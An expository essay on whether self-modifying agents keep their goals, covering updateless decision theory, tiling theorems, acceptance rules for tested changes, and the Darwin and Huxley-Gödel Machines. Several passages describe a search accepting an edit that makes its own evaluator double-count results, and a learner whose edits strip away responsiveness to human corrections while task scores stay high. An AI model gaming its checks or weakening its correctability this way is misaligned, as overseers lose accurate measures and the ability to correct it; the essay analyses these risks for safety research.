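Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an attempt at a rule that agents would have no reason to replace. Wei Dai introduced it in 2009, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It therefore scores actions with its original beliefs, or prior, without updating them on what it has seen.

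Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" shows the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying is a pure loss. A causal agent refuses at that point, and so does an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which scores actions by what they are evidence for. Before the toss, either agent would have gained by binding itself to pay. The updateless agent pays without having bound itself.

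*Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, a forum post, argues that an updateless agent does not need to make commitments or modify itself, because it already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make. But the post also considers a predictor that keeps coming back to demand another $10 for the same toss. If the $100 depends on meeting every demand, an agent that foresaw them would agree to pay up to nine times. An agent whose prior ignored the possibility has no such calculation to rely on. *Coherent care* counts this dependence on a prior as a real drawback of UDT, because the theory does not supply one, and it is unclear, for example, which mathematical truths a prior should already include.

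Dai proposed two versions of UDT. The original, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

response to o = the action a that maximises E[u | my response to o is a].

Here o is an observation, which includes everything the agent remembers and so plays the part of the history. E is the expected value under the prior, and u is utility. UDT 1.1, from 2010, chooses the whole policy at once:

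policy = the policy π that maximises E[u | my policy is π].

Dai made the change because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It always knows which round it is in, but it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each.

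UDT 1.1 compares all four possible policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and either mixed policy is worth $0, so it presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. Suppose it treats the two presses as independent and assigns probability q to pressing green in the other round. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below one third. If it expects red in both rounds, it presses red in both and gets $5, and changing either press alone would reduce that to $0.

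This agent has a motive to rewrite itself, because it would get $10 if it could press green in the first round and force itself to press green in the second. The problem arises only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If they looked identical, UDT 1.0 would choose one response for both and press green.

### Self-modifying actions and fair environments

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Whether an agent trusts another therefore depends on which modifications are available. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is, although the researchers say that theorems of this kind are far from providing practical advice.

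In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action specifies the next policy. Demski and colleagues instead start with a fixed set of actions and label some of them as self-modifying, with a list of the responses each one changes. Every self-modifying action also has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

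The effective policy is what the agent ends up doing once its modifications have taken effect. To find it, we replace a self-modifying action with its double, write the forced responses directly into the policy, and repeat until no self-modifying actions remain. Suppose the workshop machine's policy is to work in the morning while rewiring itself to drill in the afternoon, when it would otherwise mill. Its effective policy is to work and pretend to rewire itself in the morning, then drill in the afternoon.

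Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends in a single policy. That excludes both endless loops of modifications and conflicting modifications whose result depends on which one we process first. The model also requires every modification to be certain to work, so it cannot represent a rewrite that goes wrong.

The fairness assumption requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. An environment may punish agents for walking east, because they can choose to walk in another direction, but it may not punish them for running on a certain type of chip or being written in C++ instead of Python. A tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because otherwise the environment could punish any agent that kept its decision rule.

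Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. Arbital describes UDT's fair problems as those where the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any possible input, including inputs it never receives. *Coherent care* includes a similar restriction in its definition of a decision problem. The problem can depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs in real or imaginary situations, but not on its source code.

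The assumption is looser than modification independence. In the earlier example, a supplier leaves a part at every step for any machine running Idler. The environment is unfair if the supplier reads the program's name and ignores what the machine does, but fair if the supplier rewards any machine that is going to idle from then on, whatever its program. Modification independence still excludes the fair version, but there the machine doesn't need to modify itself, because it can idle from the start and collect the full 10.

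Fairness would fail if developers shut down every agent whose code contained a certain planning routine, regardless of how the agent behaved. An agent with that routine might then delete it, even if doing so left its behaviour unchanged.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Theorem 1 of Demski and colleagues shows that, assuming only fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so by fairness the two have the same expected utility. The agent might still choose a self-modifying policy to break a tie, but it would lose nothing by doing so.

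The researchers find this theorem unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 selects every response in a single calculation, so the agent has no later choices to trust. Even if it repeats the calculation before each action, it does no real reasoning about its other selves. They also consider the method infeasible for a powerful agent, which has to do new thinking in new situations.

They want theorems consistent with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting everything the successor will do. It has to rely on more abstract knowledge, such as the rule the successor uses to make choices. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar need in systems that revise their own self-improvement mechanism. Guarantees for the old mechanism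 may not hold for the new one, so somebody has to check them again.

### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better because the agent chooses each response while still uncertain about the others. But UDT 1.0 has the coordination problem, so any theorem about it has to exclude cases like the two buttons.

Theorem 2 does this with an assumption called policy coordination. If another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent judges that response alone. The button example violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent that expects to press red in the other round judges green to be worse.

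Policy coordination and fairness together imply that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did. The effective version of its policy replaces that action with an ordinary one and is just as good overall. By policy coordination, the ordinary action must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues are again dissatisfied, because the agent trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

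Theorem 3 is their attempt to have the agent reason about its decision rule instead. It makes five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: taking a self-modifying action has the same expected utility as taking its ordinary double when the agent would give the forced response anyway.
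- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "the later action in the best pair, whichever that is" as it would from the best pair if it could name both actions. (The argmax is the option with the highest value.)
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose its later action by UDT 1.0.

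In the proof, m is a self-modifying action, m̂ is its ordinary double, and f is the later action that m forces. The letter a stands for any ordinary action now, and b for any later action. The argument is a chain:

E[u | m]
= E[u | m̂ and f]
≤ max over a of E[u | a and f]
≤ max over a and b of E[u | a and b]
≤ max over a of E[u | a and the later half of the best pair]
= max over a of E[u | a and whatever UDT 1.0 picks later]
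= max over a of E[u | a].

The first and last lines together show that m is no better than the best ordinary action.

We can follow the chain in a workshop where the machine acts once in the morning and once in the afternoon. These are its expected utilities for each pair of ordinary actions:

| | Drill in the afternoon | Mill in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the morning | 5 | 3 |
| Idle in the morning | 4 | 2 |

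Let m be "idle, and rewire myself to mill".

| What the machine does | Expected utility | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Idles and rewires itself to mill | 2 | Starting point |
| Idles, and would mill anyway | 2 | Fine-grained fairness |
| Takes the best morning action, then mills | 3 | Idling is only one option in the morning |
| Takes the best pair of actions | 5 | Milling is only one option in the afternoon |
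| Takes the best morning action, then the afternoon half of the best pair | at least 5 | Faith in joint argmax |
| Takes the best morning action, then whatever its rule picks | the same | Action coordination |
| Takes the best morning action | the same | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

Rewiring itself to drill is no better, because that would bring at most 5. Demski and colleagues consider the theorem Vingean because the machine only has to know that it will follow its rule, not that it will drill.

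They call all their results "mathematical sketches" and say the limits on self-modification are obviously severe. An agent under these limits cannot replace its decision rule, since that would change many responses at once. They think later work could relax these limits considerably, but they expect some restriction to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still to come.

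### When a forced choice differs from a free one

Fine-grained fairness excludes a real reason for an updateless agent to distrust its later self. A later decision may be correlated with facts that the earlier decision is not, and the earlier agent may then think it a mistake to let the later one act on those correlations. This objection appears in a discussion of the forum post *In defense of open minded UDT*.

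Suppose a second workshop has a similar machine, and by the afternoon both will run the same calculation about whether to share their parts. If the first machine decides in the afternoon, its choice is good evidence about what the other will do. If it fixes its choice in the morning, while the two still differ, that choice may be no evidence about the other machine. "Share in the afternoon" and "rewire myself to share in the afternoon" then have different expected utilities, although the first machine shares its parts in both cases.

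The gap could be much larger between a person and an AI. A person who programs an AI to take some action may be deciding much as other people would. If the AI instead makes that decision itself centuries later, its choice may correlate mainly with the choices of other advanced AIs.

One reply in the discussion is that tiling always depends on assumptions, so the useful task is to find out under what conditions an agent tiles. That seems reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it is less reassuring for designers. They most want to understand agents that think for much longer than their predecessors or run on very different hardware, and this assumption is least plausible for those agents.

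### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Demski and colleagues single out faith in joint argmax as a weakness of their proof. It requires the agent to believe that its later action will be the best one available, and also to expect that action to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name. The agent must expect this even though it may not know what the later action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

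For an agent whose beliefs obey the ordinary rules of probability, the violation seems to be complete. Suppose the workshop machine intends to work in the morning. It is certain that it will follow its rule in the afternoon, but only 80% sure that the rule will pick drilling. Its expected utility from working is then the average

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6.

If it rewires itself to drill, it expects 5, so it prefers the modification. Theorem 3 applies to this machine only if its average of 5 and 3 equals 5, which requires it to be certain that it will drill. In that case, it has predicted its later choice. An agent can safely be uncertain about which later action it will choose only if the possible actions are equally good.

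Certainty also brings back the problem of dividing by zero. If the machine gives milling a probability of zero, the values in that column of the table are undefined.

An agent could escape the averaging argument if it hadn't finished working out what its own beliefs imply. It might then be confident about the value of its best later action without having consistent probabilities for the individual actions. But such an agent lacks logical omniscience, and Theorem 3 does not cover how it should reason. In the proof, the agent also forms expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest the framework of Christiano and colleagues for this, but note that no computer could carry it out in practice.

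Their proposal starts from the logical inductors described in the previous section. UDT fits these badly at first because it relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which can be almost anything in a logical inductor.

The researchers think an updateless agent could cope with a poor prior if it behaved as though it had updated whenever that was advantageous. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose the predictor's payment on tails depends only on what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses. If h is the agent's estimate of the chance of heads after seeing them, paying is worthwhile when

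100 × (1 − h) > 10 × h, or h < 10/11.

The agent should therefore use the evidence. But if the payment depends on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay as it would with a fair coin.

Demski and colleagues want the same flexibility for things that an agent learns by calculating. This requires redefining "observation", because calculation changes an agent's beliefs without any new percept. They propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation. A sentence listing all those beliefs is far longer than any the agent has yet assigned a probability, so the inductor needs extra rules for sentences of that size. They suggest several, including a modified inductor by Sam Eisenstat, and conjecture that some combination will give a better tiling theorem. Demski's earlier attempt with Martín Soto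 produced no tiling theorem, only a version of UDT that the 2025 paper describes as "not a very good one".

### Replacing omniscience with experience

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, instead lets the agent learn the values it needs. It is unsigned and undated, but it cites a text from September 2025 and was online by June 2026. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student whose listed projects include a "cyclic ablation paper". Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, reported an experiment that matches that description, so Eduard Kapelko is probably the manuscript's author. There is no sign of peer review.

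The first result is simple and seems correct. Suppose faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, so that the agent may undervalue its later choice by that much. The chain in Theorem 3 uses this assumption only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities. The error therefore passes straight through:

E[u | m] ≤ max over a of E[u | a] + ε.

The machine that was 80% sure it would drill undervalued its later choice by 0.4, so no self-modification could look more than 0.4 better than working. The bound covers every modification only if ε is the largest error across all pairs of observations that a modification connects.

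The manuscript then allows for errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its decision procedure. With utilities between 0 and 1, each adds an error term that depends on how likely the agent thinks the corresponding assumption is to fail. The total bound is the sum of the three error terms.

The manuscript shows that the errors can shrink when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent", a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. It tests hypotheses that each pair a recommended action with a predicted reward, and it keeps relying on a hypothesis only if the rewards are at least as high as predicted. If the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives for each pair of actions, its average error approaches zero.

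The agent can keep making large errors even as its average error shrinks. Suppose it is wrong by 0.4 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After 1,000 rounds its average error is 0.0016, but there will always be another bad round. This matters little if each modification changes a single response, as the theorem assumes. But if an agent could rewrite itself permanently, one bad round might be enough for it to do so.

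The version of the result without special exploration keeps limited self-modification and fine-grained fairness, and adds three structural conditions:

- The agent's action in one situation gives no information about its action in another.
- One ordinary action is strictly best now, whatever the agent does later. Working in the morning meets this condition in the table above, but neither button does.
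- The best action available now is not a self-modifying one.

The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. If it holds, an agent that knows the true values has no strict preference for self-modification, so the proof only has to show that the agent's estimates approach those values. The condition about independent actions is also hard to reconcile with the idea that one rule makes all the agent's choices, since each choice would then normally give information about the others.

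The manuscript offers two ways to drop the independence condition. In one, the agent checks that the action it actually takes is the best ordinary action, no matter what it does later. It then has no reason to modify itself, but it may settle into a way of acting that is not the best available.

Alternatively, the agent can explore by committing to try every pair of ordinary present and later actions infinitely often, but in an ever smaller share of rounds. All three structural conditions then become unnecessary, provided that each pair has a constant average reward. The agent can learn the value of a self-modification without risking a real one by taking its ordinary double now and the forced action later, since fine-grained fairness gives that pair the same value.

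*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier forum post, warned that the tiling argument fails if the agent takes exploratory steps, although other parts of the approach needed well-defined expectations for actions the agent would not normally take. The manuscript deals with this by letting exploration become rare enough not to affect the average. This suits a workshop where a bad choice ruins a few parts, but not one where some pair of actions destroys the machine, because the agent could not try that pair twice.

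The manuscript also offers little support for the Vingean principle. Its agent keeps an estimate for every pair of actions and selects the best pair, which is a small version of the whole-policy choice that Demski and colleagues found unsatisfying. If one pair clearly has the highest value, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses a worse pair falls to zero. The agent comes to trust its later choice because it has faced the same choice many times, and it could not gain that experience with a successor that faces new problems.

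The proof also depends on the agent and its successor sharing one set of beliefs. According to the manuscript, a central step would have to be rewritten if the successor forms its own. The manuscript's suggestion, which draws on Demski's unfinished follow-up to the 2025 paper, is that the earlier agent might pass on the structure of its reasoning instead of a prediction of what the successor will do. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea of letting separate instances of a UDT agent communicate came from Scott Garrabrant, after Demski presented the tiling results at a conference.

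## What happens when the optimiser moves by small, tested changes?

The agents described so far mostly compare whole sets of policies, or reason about what their successors will do. Programs that modify themselves in practice usually try a change, test it, and keep it if the result looks good. Such a search has four parts:

- a current policy
- a source of proposed changes, such as random mutation or a language model that suggests edits to the code
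- an estimate of each candidate's value, usually a score on some tests
- an acceptance rule based on these estimates.

An optimiser that moves by small, tested changes is doing a local search. It compares the current policy only with policies that differ slightly from it, whereas an omniscient optimiser would compare all policies at once.

Suppose the workshop machine has two settings, speed and coolant. Applying coolant takes time, but without it the tool overheats at high speed. The four possible policies have these values:

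| | Coolant off | Coolant on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 2 | 8 |

The machine changes one setting at a time and accepts only improvements. Suppose it starts slow with the coolant off, a policy worth 5. Turning the coolant on would lower the value to 4, and speeding up instead would lower it to 2. The machine rejects both changes and stays at 5 forever, although a policy worth 8 is two changes away. Its policy is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than every policy one change away but not the best overall.

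The result can also depend on the order of the proposals. If the machine starts slow with the coolant on, either speeding up or turning off the coolant is an improvement. It reaches 8 if the proposal to speed up comes first, but stops at 5 if the proposal to turn off the coolant comes first.

These failures waste opportunities, but they don't threaten the goal. As long as the estimates are right, the machine never gets worse by its original utility function.

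A change to the evaluator is more serious. Suppose the machine's own code counts the finished parts, and a proposed edit makes it count each part twice. If the acceptance rule relies on the candidate's count, the measured value doubles and the edit passes. The machine doesn't have to foresee this, because a trial-and-error search can find such an edit by chance and keep it for its score. The search then resembles the hedonistic agent, which scores the future by whatever function its successor has. A separate counter that no edit can change would prevent this.

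### Which disturbances leave the target alone

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* helps to explain when a search keeps moving towards the same target. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The range of starting points is called the "basin of attraction". Examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a building site together with its builders, who replace a wall if somebody removes it overnight.

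Flint also gives the example of a program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it by a small step that reduces (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, it continues from the new value and reaches the same answer.

Contrary to the essay, the basin doesn't include every number the computer can represent. From −1, the program converges to minus the square root of 2. From 0, it stops immediately, because the slope there is zero. From 30, with Flint's step size of 0.001, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess grows without limit. Like the workshop machine, the program can end up in different places depending on where it starts.

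Changing the 2 in the formula to a 3, however, makes the program converge just as reliably to the square root of 3. Flint calls a system "retargetable" if a tiny change can give it a new target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers can make it take the vase somewhere else. Flint points out that systems with a clear division between the optimising "engine" and the object being optimised may tolerate large disturbances to the object but only small ones to the engine.

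Self-modification can change the evaluator used to test each change, as well as the policy being optimised. In the workshop example, a bad change to the speed setting can be corrected because changing it back will score better in later tests. An edit to the parts counter changes the target itself. The search then continues efficiently towards the new target, and no later test using the altered counter will reverse the edit. The original target therefore stays fixed only if accepted changes cannot reach the evaluator, or if something outside the search restores it.

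A fixed target doesn't guarantee a good result either. Flint's definition allows the target set to contain several local minima, such as the dips in an uneven valley floor. In the workshop search, the target set contains both the policies worth 8 and 5.

### How test errors accumulate

A search can also lose its goal when the evaluator is out of reach, because tests make mistakes. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of harming the goal, and these chances are independent. The probability of at least one harmful change among 100 is

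1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

The probability depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. It would be only 1% if they always occurred together, and 100% if no two ever occurred together. Real errors are probably related, because a search that reuses the same tests will keep missing the same kinds of error.

The 1% in this calculation is the share of accepted changes that are harmful. That share can be much higher than the share of harmful proposals that the test accepts. Suppose only one proposal in 50 is a real improvement and the rest do harm. If a test accepts 80% of the improvements and 1% of the harmful proposals, about 38% of the changes it accepts will be harmful. After ten accepted changes, the chance that at least one is harmful is over 99%.

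Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the winning score. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and would each solve half of all possible tasks. If each agent is tested on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the highest score will be about 59% on average. This score would look like progress, although the search had only selected the luckiest agent. Testing the winner on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

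### Limiting what a learner can become

Under some conditions, a rule for accepting changes can give a guarantee that does not weaken as changes accumulate. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first released in 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) proves such a result. The version published in 2026 contains no experiments.

It divides a learner into five parts that self-modification might change:

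- the update rule, which determines how the learner adjusts to data
- the representation, which determines what predictors the learner can express
- the architecture, which determines how information flows between its components
- the substrate, which is the machine and memory it runs on
- the "metacognitive" part, which selects and approves changes.

The "utility-learning tension" arises when a change improves the learner's utility on its limited evidence but weakens the conditions it needs to learn reliably. Suppose the workshop machine learns to tell good parts from faulty ones using one measurement between −1 and 1. It calculates a polynomial of this measurement and classifies the part as good if the result is positive.

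With a polynomial of degree 0, the machine must put every part in the same class. With degree 1, it can fit any labelling of two parts with different measurements, and each further degree lets it fit one more. At degree 99, it can fit any labelling of 100 such parts, even a random one. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to past parts, so a rule that rewards fit may keep raising the degree. But a perfect fit to 100 parts at degree 99 is no evidence that the machine will classify the next part correctly.

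The VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is the degree plus one. The paper considers the family of all predictors that the learner could reach through changes its decision rule allows. Its main theorem is that the learner keeps a guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension.

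Limiting each version of the learner separately is not enough. Suppose each version contains a single fixed rule for classifying parts, so each version has a VC dimension of 0. If there is a version for every labelling of every finite set of parts, choosing among the versions is as unrestricted as choosing among all the rules.

The proof applies a standard theorem of learning theory to the combined family, a choice the paper presents as its main technical novelty. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner above the limit will fail. As the paper acknowledges, large neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

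A finite limit on VC dimension is easy to meet, so designers also need the limit to be small compared with the amount of test data they have. If every version of a program must fit into one megabyte, the VC dimension of the whole family is at most 8 million. But a standard worst-case calculation requires about a billion test tasks to guarantee that every such program's score is within 5 percentage points of its true success rate. For a list of 80 programs fixed before the test, about 1,600 tasks are enough to give the same guarantee with 95% confidence.

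### A two-gate acceptance rule

The paper turns this requirement into an acceptance rule with two conditions:

1. measured error of the new version ≤ measured error of the old version − (2ε + τ)
2. every predictor available to the new version belongs to a fixed family with capacity at most K.

Here ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the fixed family is within ε of its true error. The smallest real improvement the designers will accept is τ.

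Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01, and the current version has a measured error of 0.30. A new version passes the first gate only if its measured error is 0.25 or less. Its true error is then at most 0.27, while the old version's true error is at least 0.28. The real improvement is therefore at least 0.01.

The margin ε covers the whole fixed family at once, so the chance that the guarantee fails does not grow with the number of changes. If the guarantee holds, it holds for every accepted change, and the 63% calculation no longer applies. The rule can also accept only a limited number of changes. For example, if the first version's true error is 0.30 and the best predictor in the family has a true error of 0.10, the rule can accept at most 20 changes that each reduce the true error by at least 0.01.

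However, the rule rejects many real improvements. In this example, a version that is truly better by 0.03 would normally fail the first gate.

The guarantee also requires that the test examples come from the same fixed source as future data, and that the designers choose the family and thresholds before they see the test results. If several parts of the learner can change at once, the capacity limit must cover their combined effect. Most importantly, the gates must stay in place, and the paper warns that an agent maximising its utility may face pressure to weaken them. One option is a rule that allows a change to the gates only if it preserves the same limit, but that rule then needs protection too. The paper acknowledges that it does not solve this regress.

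An accurate test can also be incomplete. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. Successive edits reduce the weight on corrections almost to zero, but the learner still does well at its tasks, so a rule that accepts edits based only on task performance would approve every one. The paper therefore proposes testing directly how much a batch of corrections changes the learner, and reserving some of the learner's capacity for future corrections.

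### Balancing repairs against new failures

Many self-modifying agents use their failures to decide what to change. An edit may then repair the failed tasks but break others that used to succeed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* addresses this problem with another rule called "Two-Gate", whose conditions are different:

- The improvement on previously failed tasks must contribute at least a certain amount to the overall score.
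- The average size of the changes on previously successful tasks must stay below a certain limit.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit raises its average score on those tasks by 0.125. This adds 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 to the overall score. On the other 60%, scores change by an average of at most 0.05. Even if all of those changes are losses, they lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so it still rises by at least 0.02. The full rule also subtracts margins for errors in the estimates.

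To bound the risk over a series of changes, the paper adds up the probabilities of an estimation failure at each step. To keep the total risk at or below 5% over 100 steps, designers can allow 0.05% at each. Allowing less risk per step requires more test data. The errors don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold. If no estimate fails, the guaranteed gains from all accepted changes add up.

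The theorems also show why such a search may stop. It can accept a good change only if someone or something proposes it. If 1% of proposals meet the requirements, a batch of 100 independent proposals has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. The paper also constructs a case in which, after a successful first change, the agent can never generate another acceptable one. A rule based only on immediate gain would accept that first change.

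Another obstacle is a ceiling on the score beyond which the rule cannot confirm further progress. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, the limit on changes to successful tasks is 0.05, and estimation errors account for another 0.055. The ceiling is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.055 = 0.90.

Better versions may exist above 0.90, but the possible losses and errors are too large for the rule to accept them. A second rule in the paper uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case, and can confirm some improvements above 0.90.

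The paper mentions several recent programs with simpler safeguards. HarnessX checks whether a change breaks tasks that the agent could already solve. Self-Harness requires the total score to rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither. MOSS asks the user for approval before installing a change, and can restore the old version if the new one fails basic checks. The theory assumes a fixed reward, so even its strongest guarantee covers the goal only as far as the reward represents it.

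### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known program of this type, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. The agent can change its tools, prompts and way of working, but the language model stays fixed.

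Each round goes as follows:

1. The program selects a parent from its archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few existing children, but every agent has some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

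The new agent doesn't need a higher score than its parent to join the archive, which helps the search escape local optima. In the workshop example, an archive would keep the slow machine with coolant, worth 4, and a later round could use it to reach the fast machine with coolant, worth 8.

The archive also affects how errors accumulate. After 80 rounds, the best agent may be only ten changes away from the first, because the other changes belong to different branches. With an independent 1% risk per change, the chance that at least one of those ten is harmful is about 10%, compared with 55% for a single line of 80 changes. But if a harmful change raises the score, the program is more likely to select the agents that carry it.

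Zhang and colleagues ran the program for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix problems in existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the program developed better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a procedure for agents to review proposed solutions.

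The full program also did better than two reduced versions. In one, the original agent produced every modification, so improvements in coding never helped with later changes. The other had no archive and always modified the latest agent. The comparison suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed to the full program's performance.

### What the benchmark scores show

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because they believed all its tasks were solvable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI had published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

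These flaws make the absolute scores hard to interpret. They matter less when comparing the first agent with the best one, because both used the same language model and faced the same benchmark. A rise of 30 percentage points is also much larger than the lucky winner's advantage in the earlier example. The improvement on Polyglot is separate evidence, and Zhang and colleagues consider its tasks less likely to appear in training data.

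The results are therefore good evidence that the program became better at coding tasks of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about whether its goals survived. If the designers want software that is correct, secure and easy to maintain, the tests measure only part of what they want. An edit might help the agent pass more tests but make it careless with files the tests don't cover. Its score would rise, and the search would be more likely to select it as a parent. To detect the problem, the designers would need to test for the neglected qualities, preferably with tests the search never uses.

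The Darwin Gödel Machine does protect its evaluator in one respect, because its agents can't modify the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. In Flint's terms, the agents can change the object of the search, but the main part of the engine stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the program modify these rules too.

### Judging a change by its descendants

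The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents with better coding scores are also better at improving themselves. This seems plausible, since modifying an agent's code is itself a coding task. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

They propose to judge each agent by its "clade", a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's "clade-metaproductivity" is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. The program can't know this in advance, so it estimates it from past tests:

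estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has taken 20 tests.

| | Passed by the agent | Passed by its children | Estimate for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 and 7 | 27/60 = 45% |
| B | 9 | 13 and 14 | 36/60 = 60% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, because A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, but not always, because it uses Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random value from a range that matches the evidence so far, then chooses the agent with the highest value. Agents with few test results have wide ranges, so the program sometimes chooses them and collects more evidence about them.

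The program also separates testing from reproduction. It can give any agent one more task at any time, so it doesn't have to complete a long series of tests on a new agent that keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues measured how closely different estimates correlated with long-term improvement. Their own estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks, while those used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third program, SICA, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.67%, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the other two programs, and it used 2.38 times less computing time.

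The lead in score is less impressive than the saving in time. Two equally good agents, each tested on a separate random set of 500 tasks, would differ by 3.3 percentage points or more over a quarter of the time by chance alone. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on one model and one set of tasks. The agent had been developed on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, and they ran it on SWE-bench Lite with the larger GPT-5. It matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents, which is what the paper means by "human-level". This is evidence that the changes were useful beyond the original tests, although both benchmarks come from the same larger collection of coding tasks.

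### How close this comes to the Gödel machine

Judging a change by its descendants resembles Schmidhuber's target theorem, which takes all the later consequences of a rewrite into account. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true clade-metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The assumptions are:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
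- The program can repeat its tests, and earlier events don't affect the results.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

These assumptions remove much of the original problem's difficulty, which came from having a single life and from proof searches that used a lot of computation. The theorem also requires the true clade-metaproductivity, but the program only estimates it from the descendants produced so far. The estimate averages over the clade, while the true quantity depends on the clade's best agent. The program reduces this difference by testing strong agents more often, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the estimate.

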